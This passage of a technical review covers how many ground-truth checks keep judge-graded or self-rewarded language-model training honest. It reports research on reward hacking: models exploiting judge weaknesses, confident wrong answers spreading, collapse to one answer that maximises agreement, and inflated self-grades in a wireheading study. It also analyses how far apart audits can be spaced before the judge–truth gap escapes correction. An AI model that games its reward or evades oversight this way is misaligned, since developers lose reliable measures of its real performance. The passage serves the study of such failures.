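Rare faults are harder to catch than common ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 tasks, or 0.1 percent, have a fault that lets wrong answers pass. A developer who checks 1 percent of the tasks at random will miss all 100 with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. To cut that risk to 5 percent, the developer would have to check about 3 percent of the tasks, or 3,000. If only ten tasks have the fault, a 1 percent check misses all of them 90 percent of the time. Meanwhile, the solver may train on every faulty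 task several times and learn to exploit the fault before anyone has seen it.

### How many checks a judge can save

Statisticians use the same correction to estimate averages. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few trusted measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. To estimate the share of correct answers, a developer would take the judge's acceptance rate on a large set of answers and subtract its average error on a small checked set. The subtracted term is an estimate of the judge–truth gap. The idea comes from survey sampling, and it needs no assumption about how the judge works. The 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

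1.96 √(σ_e²/n + σ_G²/N),

where n is the number of checks, N is the number of unchecked answers, σ_e² is the variance of the judge's errors and σ_G² is the variance of its grades. If N is very large, only the first term matters.

If a judge accepts 90 percent of 100,000 answers, including all of the 60 percent that are correct, combining its grades with 400 ground-truth checks gives an interval of plus or minus 4.5 percentage points for the share of correct answers. The 400 checks alone would give 4.8 points, so this judge hardly helps. A better judge that accepts 65 percent of the same answers, again including every correct answer, narrows the interval to 2.2 points, which would take almost 2,000 checks without a judge.

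With a bad judge, the original method can do worse than using no judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions, so the result is essentially never worse than with true labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a guide to the method, stresses that poor predictions only reduce efficiency, but that the predictions must be generated independently of the data used for the correction. A developer can easily break this condition by retraining a judge on a set of checks and then measuring its error on the same checks, which makes the judge look better than it is.

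*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many ground-truth checks a judge can save when grades are yes-or-no and the checks are chosen at random. The judge can multiply the effective number of checks by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its grades and the true ones. If the judge is right no more often than the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half, so even an unlimited supply of its grades can at most halve the number of checks needed. This limit matters for self-graded training, where the judge is often the same model as the solver or one of similar ability.

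In many cases, the savings in their experiments were even smaller. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The savings grew when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no grades, but the factor was still below two for a model stronger than the judge.

The limit has exceptions. If a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the number of checks can fall by a factor of up to 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could in principle reduce the checks twentyfold. A judge can be this much more accurate than the model when judging is much easier than answering, or when a developer has plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

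High agreement with experts doesn't show that a judge will reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose that 90 percent of answers are correct and a judge accepts 90 percent of answers at random. It agrees with the truth 82 percent of the time but saves no checks. Dorner and colleagues show that judges that save no checks can exist at any rate of agreement below 100 percent. They also show that a judge with 90 percent agreement can have a gap of 0.10 in either direction.

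Later work mostly concerns when to use a judge and where to put the checks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge improves most on human grading alone when about half the answers are right, and that a more accurate judge helps in a wider range of cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs and recommends assigning more of them to the kinds of item where the judge's ratings are hard to predict. *The RAT* (2026) added grades from GPT-4o mini to 200 human-annotated examples, but the judge accepted so many wrong answers that large numbers of its grades could not replace even a modest amount of human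 annotation.

### Using the correction during training

Training needs a new correction at every update, whereas estimating an average needs only one. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study updates that combine a few true labels with many labels from a cheaper model, the teacher. They prove that if the update has to be right on average, its noise cannot fall below S/n, no matter how many teacher labels are added. The n is the number of true labels in the batch, and S is the part of their variation that the teacher's labels do not explain.

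Their method therefore tolerates some bias. It gives the true labels a weight *a* between 0 and 1, and the best weight for a single update is

*a* = B²/(B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the teacher's bias. If B² equals S/n, the best weight is 0.5, and the expected squared error is half what it would be without bias. With four times as many true labels, the weight rises to 0.8. So an accurate teacher deserves more trust, and a larger supply of checks makes it less necessary to rely on the teacher.

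In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with true labels for 1 percent of the examples and a teacher that was wrong on 20 percent of the rest. Their method reached 77 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for an unbiased correction and 64 percent for the true labels alone. When they trained a model on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 72.1 percent with true grades for 5 percent of the questions and 75.2 percent with true grades for 30 percent. With 5 percent true labels and a teacher no better than chance, the method still beat the true labels alone by five points, which is hard to explain because such a teacher provides no information about the truth.

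The best weight for one update may also be too low for a long run, because noise averages out over thousands of updates but a bias that keeps the same direction adds up. The paper's guarantee includes the remaining bias as long as *a* stays below 1, and its appendix describes a variant that removes this bias over time.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) instead made its checks before training. It used about a hundred labels to remove a judge's bias and to make the judge's stated probabilities match how often it was right. The judge then served as the reward. The model trained this way saw no reference answers and gained 4.65 points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the same gain as from training with the answer key. On problems that the model mostly failed, the judge's probabilities were no longer reliable, and the judge did worse than the answer key as a reward. A hundred checks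 can be enough to correct an error that is similar across all problems, but they provide little information about kinds of problem that rarely appear among them.

### How bad a judge can be

Many developers don't correct their judge at all. Whether training then improves the model depends on the share of right answers the judge accepts (its true-positive rate) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (its false-positive rate). The first rate minus the second is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed that in a simplified model of training, the sign of J determines whether the AI gets better or worse.

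The reason is fairly simple. With grades of 0 and 1, a right answer earns the true-positive rate on average and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate, so right answers lead by J. The training method they study divides each answer's advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the grades. If p is the share of wrong answers to a question, then in the simplest case p changes over time at the rate

−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

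where η depends on the size of the training steps. Everything in this expression except J is positive. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0, and if J is below zero, it rises towards 1. At J = 0 it has no tendency to move either way. A lower positive J only slows learning. At J = 0.5, for instance, training takes roughly twice as many steps. The title refers to this distinction between how fast training goes and where it ends up.

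Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against tests and deliberately flipped some of the results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows the share it solved after 1,410 training steps.

| Youden's J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
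|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

A J of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. In the two runs with J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The formula accounts for this difference. At the start, when 87 percent of answers were wrong, σ was about 0.44 for the lenient judge and 0.19 for the strict one, so learning should begin more than twice as fast with the strict judge.

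The runs were too short to show whether a noisy judge eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The theory also requires that the model sometimes gets the question right and sometimes wrong, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. The common penalty for moving too far from the starting model changes where the share of wrong answers settles, but not whether it rises or falls. With a negative J, the share settles between its starting value and 1, instead of at 1.

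A more serious limitation is that the experiment flipped results at random and kept the error rates fixed. Real judges make systematic errors, and training changes how often those errors occur. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of right answers, 10 percent of ordinary wrong answers, and 95 percent of wrong answers that confidently claim to have double-checked the result. At first, 40 percent of answers are right, 59 percent are ordinary wrong answers, and 1 percent are confident wrong answers. J is then 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69, which looks safe. But training removes the ordinary wrong answers, and given enough time the confident ones can spread because the judge accepts them most often. Once only confident wrong answers remain among the errors, J is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. A developer who measured J only at the start would miss this drop. Self-play can also collapse while J is still positive.

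### Mixing true grades with the judge's

Suppose the developer gives a random share q of answers their true grade and leaves the rest to the judge, without enlarging the corrections. True grades have a J of 1, so the mixture has a J of

q + (1 − q)J.

If the judge's J is positive or zero, any check rate makes the mixture positive. If it is negative, q must exceed −J/(1 − J). The table gives the minimum q for perfect checks and for unreliable checks with a J of 0.5.

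| Judge's J | Minimum rate with perfect checks | Minimum rate with checks whose J is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| −0.1 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| −0.15 | 13.0% | 23.1% |
| −0.5 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

A check rate just above the minimum isn't much use, because learning is extremely slow. If the judge's J is −0.1 and perfect checks are used 10 percent of the time, the mixture has a J of 0.01, so training takes roughly a hundred times as many steps as it would with a perfect judge. At 20 percent, J is 0.12, which is twelve times higher but still weak.

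If checks are expensive, the developer can give each one more weight in training. With a judge at −0.1 and a check rate of 1 percent, training moves in the right direction once a true grade counts about ten times as much as a judge's grade. At this rate, the correction formula in effect counts each check a hundred times, which removes the judge's influence on average but adds much more noise. Yu and colleagues use a milder version of the same idea when they give extra weight to their scarce human examples.

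These minimums apply to each kind of question separately. A developer who checks 20 percent of easy questions and no hard ones may report an average rate of 10 percent, but the judge alone still grades the hard ones. What the model learns on easy questions may carry over to hard ones, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. The minimums also assume that the model cannot predict which answers the developer will check.

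### How far apart checks can be

So far the checks have been spread evenly over the answers. Many laboratories instead check at intervals, for instance by refitting the judge every few hundred steps. Suppose that the judge–truth gap grows by d at each training step, and that a round of checks every k steps removes a share c of it. The gap then rises and falls in a regular pattern. Just before each round it reaches its peak, which settles at

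kd/c.

If the gap grows by 0.001 per step and each round of checks removes half of it, the gap peaks at 0.10 when rounds are 50 steps apart and at 0.20 when they are 100 steps apart. Doubling the interval doubles the peak, but the gap stays bounded.

The picture changes if the gap feeds on itself. A model that has found a weakness in its judge produces more answers that exploit it, and training reinforces every one of them. Suppose that the gap grows by a fraction r of its current size at each step. Rounds of checks can shrink it over time only if

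k < −ln(1 − c)/ln(1 + r).

If the gap grows by r = 2 percent per step and each round removes c = 50 percent of it, rounds can be at most 35 steps apart. For r = 5 percent, the limit is 14 steps. Because each round halves the gap, the next round has to come before the gap doubles. With r at 2 percent and rounds every 30 steps, a gap of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.02 after ten rounds. With rounds every 40 steps, it grows to about 0.13 and keeps growing.

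In practice the gap probably grows in both ways at once. Assuming that each round halves the gap, the next table shows two cases. The gap grows per step by 0.001 in the first case, and by 0.001 plus 2 percent of its current size in the second.

| Steps between rounds | Peak gap with steady growth only | Peak gap with both kinds of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
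| 40 | 0.08 | Grows until it can grow no further |

The two columns are nearly the same at 10 steps, so frequent checks can hide that the gap grows faster as it gets larger. If a developer sees good results at 10 steps and moves to 30 to save money, the gap would grow about fifteenfold, rather than tripling as the developer would expect. Staying well below the limit is therefore much safer than staying just below it.

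More thorough checks allow longer intervals. At r = 2 percent, a round that removes 90 percent of the gap needs repeating only every 116 steps, compared with every 35 for one that removes half. Slow results shorten the interval. If a round's results take 35 steps to arrive, the gap doubles in the meantime. Removing half of the original gap then removes only a quarter of the current one, and the limit falls from 35 steps to 14. When checks take months, as with medical outcomes, this method alone may be unable to control a self-feeding gap.

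The size of each round also matters. Suppose a developer can make 4,000 checks in a run of 1,400 steps and wants to detect a doubling of the gap from 0.05 to 0.10. Ten rounds of 400 checks would show this fairly clearly, but they would be 140 steps apart, and a gap growing by 2 percent per step would grow sixteenfold in that time if nothing limited it. Forty rounds of 100 checks would come every 35 steps, but an increase of 0.05 would be only about 1.3 times the standard error, so it could easily be chance. One solution is to let every check correct the judge or the reward automatically, so that the developer doesn't have to prove the gap has grown before acting.

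r and c are unknown before a run and may change during it. Two audits give a rough estimate of r, but only if the gap is large enough to measure. The spacing rule is most useful as a warning that a schedule that worked in one run may fail in another where the gap grows a little faster.

### Why paying graders to agree can require more checks

Teachers of large classes sometimes have students grade one another's essays. A teacher can reward students whose grades agree, hoping that the easiest way to agree is to grade accurately. Economists call such schemes peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students can also agree by grading on length or number of spelling mistakes, which takes almost no effort. They prove that without access to ground truth, no scheme of the general kind they study can ensure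 that students always do best by grading honestly.

They then add occasional checks by a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, and compare two ways to reward the unchecked grades. One pays for agreement with other students. The other pays everyone the same amount whatever they report. With the flat payment, a student has reason to grade carefully if the check rate is at least

(cost of effort)/(expected reward for a careful grade when checked − expected reward for a careless one).

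If the student loses 1 point for grading carefully, and a checked grade earns 10 points on average when careful and 5 when careless, the minimum checking rate is 1/(10 − 5), or 20 percent.

Suppose instead that unchecked grades earn points for agreement. Each student gets 4 points if everyone grades by length and 3 if everyone reads carefully, since careful readers sometimes disagree. A lone careful reader in a class that grades by length gets 2. These made-up figures illustrate the proof. The teacher has to check 33 percent of grades for the class as a whole to be better off reading carefully, but 43 percent to persuade a lone student to stop grading by length while everyone else continues. The checks have to outweigh the points for agreement that a student gives up by starting to read carefully.

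Gao and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how the schemes score reports, all the schemes they knew of that reward agreement need at least as many checks as the flat reward. The result covers only the number of checks, not the total points awarded. It also assumes that the teacher picks essays to check without looking at the grades. They suggest that checking essays with suspicious grades might work better.

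Self-consistency training also rewards agreement, although a language model has no effort to save, and the mixture rule gives a similar result. Suppose that in the earlier example, where 42 beat 37 by eleven votes to five, the correct answer is 37. Majority voting then accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one, so its J on this question is −1, and more than half of the answers need a true grade before training moves towards 37. If the developer instead gave all unchecked answers the same grade, their J would be 0 and any check rate above zero would be enough, although learning would be slow. When the majority is right, the vote has a J of 1 and speeds up learning. Whether rewarding agreement reduces the number of checks needed therefore depends on how often the majority is right, which is hard to know without checking.

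### How much real data prevents collapse

Models can also drift away from real data when they are trained to imitate their own output, without a judge. Researchers call this model collapse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes the best-known early experiments, in which Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model entirely on the previous generation's output, for five to ten generations. The main sign of collapse was that rare kinds of output disappeared.

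Early studies disagreed about whether real data would prevent collapse. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers added back a small fraction of the original data in every round, which slowed collapse but did not prevent it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data remains high. It also cites a later result in which collapse persists even when real data is mixed in, and suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in each round. According to *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that accumulating human data delays the decline.

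Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, in *Lost in Retraining* (2025), study an easily analysed version of the problem. In each round, they fit a model to data it generated itself, plus m new examples from an outside source. When m = 0, the model ends up able to represent only a few possibilities, regardless of where it started.

A toy example shows why a few outside examples can make a large difference. Suppose a model produces only two words, which in reality are equally common, and each round refits it to 100 words of its own output. Chance makes one word slightly more frequent, the next round starts from the new frequencies, and nothing corrects the change. Diversity here is the probability that two words drawn at random differ. After 100 rounds, an average of 37 percent of the original diversity remains, and after 500 rounds, less than 1 percent. If about m words per round come from the real source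 instead, diversity settles at roughly 2m/(1 + 2m) of its true level. One real word per round preserves about two thirds of it indefinitely, and ten preserve 95 percent. When rounds are large, these figures hardly depend on how much of its own output the model is also trained on, so the number of real examples matters more than their share, as with the corrected reward.

Real language is much harder to preserve, because most of its variety is in rare items. A phrase that occurs once in 10,000 examples is unlikely to appear among ten or even a hundred real ones, so the model can still lose it.

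*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for a model that fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and trains only on its own output. After T generations, the expected distance from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − exp(−T²d/(128πn)),

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest number of samples in any generation. With 100 samples per dimension, this lower bound reaches 0.63 after about 200 generations. With one sample per dimension, it takes about 20. Larger samples therefore delay collapse without preventing it, and the work recommends keeping some real data, arguing that even 1 percent changes the outcome in kind.

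That figure is not a safe minimum for language models. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact ratio of human to synthetic data that training needs as an open question. It shows that a previously proved lower bound can become meaningless when a model has very many possible outputs, because the proof measures distance in a way that does not suit probabilities. Using a more suitable measure, the paper derives guarantees on the minimum rate of human data, which differs from the rate the earlier work implied.

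Experiments with more realistic mixtures cover only short runs. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* tested mixtures with up to 50 percent synthetic data over one to three rounds, and performance held up at 10 to 20 percent. These conditions are far from 1 percent real data over hundreds of rounds, and the paper places the boundary between safe training and collapse somewhere in the untested range. It also predicts that the boundary will depend on how carefully developers filter the synthetic data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* cites a 2025 result that sufficiently effective verification of synthetic data can reduce collapse, so a developer who runs out of fresh human text may be able to partly compensate with checks.

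## Experiments with no ground truth in the reward: how soon the standard detaches

How often training needs ground-truth checks depends on how fast the judge's grades diverge from the truth when nobody corrects them. Several groups have measured this by training language models, mostly on mathematics problems, with rewards that contain no ground truth. The researchers had the right answers but used them only for audits.

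### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

In one of the first reports, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, by majority voting, with 16 problems per training step and 32 answers to each. On two of three training sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems as it did when trained with the answer key.

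The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 competition problems and is harder. Accuracy at first rose as fast as in training with the answer key and roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps. It then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training continued past two passes through the problems.

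A labelled sample of 1 percent of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough to detect the fall in accuracy and choose a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. However, stopping only preserves the gains made so far. Training with the answer key kept improving the model after that point, and majority voting reached only about 75 percent of the final accuracy achieved with the answer key.

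### Why rewarding agreement sharpens existing preferences

He et al. divide rewards that come from the model alone into two families. Certainty-based rewards increase with the model's confidence, and ensemble-based rewards, such as majority voting, increase with agreement among its answers.

They prove a theorem about what majority voting does to a single problem. It assumes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has probability p, the best response to the reward and the penalty together is to raise that probability to

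p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In the earlier example, where 42 won eleven of sixteen votes, p is 0.69. With β = 1, one full round of this raises p to 0.86, three rounds to 0.98, and five to 0.997. These figures are upper limits because an actual training step makes only part of this change. As long as the majority answer stays the same and every step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. If the correct answer is 37, its probability falls from 0.31 to almost 0.

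He and colleagues call this sharpening, and they extend the analysis to the other rewards in both families. To observe it, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right and only made the model more confident in it. The preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

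The theorem covers one problem at a time, so it can't explain why accuracy on new problems rises at first or why a model ends up giving every problem the same answer. Those effects arise because the model uses the same parameters for every problem.

### How soon the collapse comes

He and colleagues then looked for settings that would prevent the fall. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO with five different rewards, and varied the randomness of its answers, the number of answers per problem, the batch size and the penalty. Nearly every run eventually declined. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

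The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which rewards predictions far from a uniform guess. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average uncertainty per word led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

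Whether and when training collapsed depended heavily on the starting model. Under majority voting, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. In a Qwen model of the same size that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, more than 80 percent of the rewards stayed correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary training with the answer key. He and colleagues therefore propose the collapse step as an efficient way to choose a model for further training. They say that it needs no true labels, but they define it as the step where reward accuracy, measured against true rewards, drops below 1 percent.

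*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depends on what a model has already learned. With self-generated rewards, Qwen models improved in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong. They failed on graph puzzles, which are rare in training data, and Llama models failed in all three areas. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded after extra training on mathematical text and worked-out reasoning.

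Step counts are a poor way to compare runs. The run in Shafayat et al. peaked after the model had worked through 6,400 to 9,600 problems, counting repeats, while the most stable run in He et al. lasted for nearly 70,000. A developer therefore cannot take a safe run length from someone else's experiment.

### Why small sets of problems escape

Whether a run detaches depends more on the number of different problems than on how often each one is repeated. He et al. trained their model for 600 steps with 32 problems per step, using six set sizes from 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more detached. When the 32-problem and 512-problem runs were each done three times, every 512-problem run collapsed and no 32-problem run did. Repetition can't be the cause, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once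 in the largest.

Training could be stable even when the rewards were wrong. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers but improved on two sets of competition problems outside the training set.

Shafayat et al. suggest that small problem sets are safe because the model soon gives the same answer every time it tries a problem, and then has nothing more to learn. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement. He et al. found that the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32, which fits this explanation.

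Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed theory. Each problem i has two possible answers, and a number z_i measures which one the model prefers, with 0 meaning undecided:

z_i = u_i + λv.

The term u_i is specific to problem i. The term v is shared by all problems, like a general habit of giving a certain answer, and λ sets the strength of its effect. Training changes u_i only when problem i comes up, but it changes v on every problem.

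This sets up a race. Each problem gradually settles on its own answer, which takes longer when there are more problems. Meanwhile, a chance imbalance in v can grow and pull all problems to the same side. It grows only while the model is still undecided on enough of them. With three votes per problem, that means a probability below about 0.79 for the preferred answer. In Ding's simulations, collapse becomes likely once the number of problems exceeds roughly

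2.6/(λ²G),

where G is larger the less confident the model is at the start. If λ is 0.1 and the preferred answers start at a probability of 0.62, G is 0.51 and the limit is about 500 problems. The simulations gave 536. Halving λ more than quadruples the limit. If the model starts above 0.79 on every problem, no number of problems causes collapse in this theory.

More data can also become harmless when a model learns a general skill, because becoming surer of its answer to one problem then makes it surer of its different answers to others. Ding adds a second shared term of strength μ for this effect, and the limit becomes 1/(λ²G/2.6 − μ²). In the same example, a μ of 0.03 raises the limit from about 500 problems to about 930. Above 0.045 there is no limit, so extra problems no longer cause collapse, although in the formula they never reduce the risk.

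Ding tested the theory on a tiny network that learned to tell which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built so that the shared push cancels out never collapsed until Ding added the push back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the numerical forecasts were poor. Forecasts from the starting network were right in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

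One of the remedies, a bonus for using both answers equally often, stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned an arbitrary rule. A developer who checks only for repeated answers would miss this kind of detachment.

Shafayat and colleagues had more success with two changes that also need no true labels. First, they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify by how strongly the votes agreed. This delayed the collapse considerably, and accuracy came close to that achieved by training on the full set with the answer key. The result fits Ding's prediction that confident models are safer. They also tried taking the majority votes once, from the starting model, and keeping them fixed. Training stayed stable, presumably because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer.

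### Judges that read the answer

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. In the simplest case, the model writes an answer and then grades it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for 500 rounds on three tasks. In one condition the self-grade was the reward, while in another the model still graded itself but an outside measure determined the reward.

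When the self-grade was the reward, it exceeded true performance by about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on judging whether film reviews were positive. On summarisation, the 8-billion-parameter model's reward reached about 0.95 while its true score was 0.05, compared with a true score of 0.20 under outside grading. The true score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so 0.05 doesn't mean that one summary in twenty was good. Ordinary overconfidence accounted for about 0.55 of the inflation on summarisation, because self-grades were that much too high even when they didn't affect the reward. The incentive added roughly 0.37.

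Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a less direct loop. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K and judged its own answers without the answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. After only two rounds of 128 questions each, the judge's acceptance rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge–truth gap grew from 0.51 to 0.74.

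Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of questions. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier answers and 89 percent of the later ones, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. In a control run that differed only in rewarding matches to the answer key, the gap barely moved and accuracy rose by about 0.03. The judge's reward was therefore the cause, but the small gain in the control run shows that this training could not have improved the model much even with true grades.

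Youden's J fell from 0.31 to 0.06 because training raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. Rad and colleagues' experiments could not show this because their error rates stayed fixed.

Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training. Llama-3.1-8B went from accepting 48 percent of them to 57 percent, and Google's Gemma-3-12B from 76 to 92 percent. A Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters went from 57 to 77 percent. Adding judges gives little protection when they accept the same wrong answers. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to approve, 55 percent of the wrong answers passed. Using this panel as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and the share accepted by a larger judge not used in training rose from 56 to 85 percent.

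### How large the gap can get

Zhou also derives that the gap cannot exceed 1 − A, where A is the model's accuracy, because only wrong answers that the judge accepts add to the gap. The limit is 0.80 for a model that is right 20 percent of the time and 0.10 for one that is right 90 percent of the time. The table compares the limit, based on accuracy before training, with the gap after training.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
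|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, similar problems, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou calls this limit falsifiable, but it is mostly arithmetic, because no judge can accept more than 100 percent of answers. It could fail only if training lowered the model's accuracy. The limit is useful for showing where a large gap is possible. A lenient judge poses little risk when the model already answers nearly everything correctly, but a large one when the model is trained at the edge of its ability.

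The main experiment has important limits. The models were small, and Zhou deliberately kept their accuracy low by making them answer in a short format without reasoning. Most developers would let a model reason, and the gap was much smaller when Zhou did. Gemma-3-12B, trained in the same way, showed inflation in only three of five runs.

However, large gaps also appeared without this restriction. Zhou let a 1.7-billion-parameter model reason freely while writing programs and had it choose the one it judged best, with no training. The gap was 0.20 with one program to choose from and 0.59 with sixteen. The share of chosen programs that passed their unit tests barely changed, from 27 to 29 percent, so selection alone was enough to favor programs the model overrated.

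### When the judge has to answer first

Zhou nearly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers on GSM8K by requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, which remained in view. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when it was only told to recompute the solution before grading. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. Used as the training reward, this version accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, although accuracy stayed about the same.

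An independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was 7 percent here. But the same model was right only about 20 percent of the time when it had to answer without reasoning, so the judge was far more capable than the model it graded, an advantage few self-graded loops have. On programming problems, having the judge answer first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23 but raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 0.59 to 0.64. The method works best on problems the judge can already solve, where a laboratory least needs ground truth.

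Self-judging can also keep working for longer when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and let the models verify their own solutions. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model began to exploit it, but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A small model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, so the result can depend on the prompt.

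### Wrong votes that cancel out

Majority voting produces strong early results even though many of the votes are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that a model learns from a whole batch of problems at once, so wrong grades do lasting harm only if they push the model in the same direction as one another. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared the update that majority voting would produce with the one from the answer key. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed the same way.

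The researchers then deliberately corrupted true grades and scored the direction of the resulting update on a scale where 1 means the same direction as the true update, 0 means unrelated and negative values mean away from it. Flipping 20 percent of the grades at random left the score at about 1. Flipping the same share according to answer length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31 percent by length made it negative. A judge with occasional unrelated errors may therefore be safer than a more accurate judge with one consistent bias. The wrong majority votes behaved like random errors. The combined update still made right answers more likely on 82 percent of the 76 problems where the vote was wrong.

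Wilson and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that label-free training can teach a model something real, but it covers only the beginning of training. They followed one model for 20 steps of 256 problems, less practice than Shafayat and colleagues' model had before its peak. The gap between reward and accuracy still grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in a run with true grades. The errors also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. By step 20, the majority answer was right on 77.2 percent of a standard set of test problems, up from 74.7 percent, but training with the answer key reached 84.5 percent. Single answers improved almost as much with votes as with true grades, so the loss was mainly in problems that the vote itself got wrong.

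### Keeping other answers available

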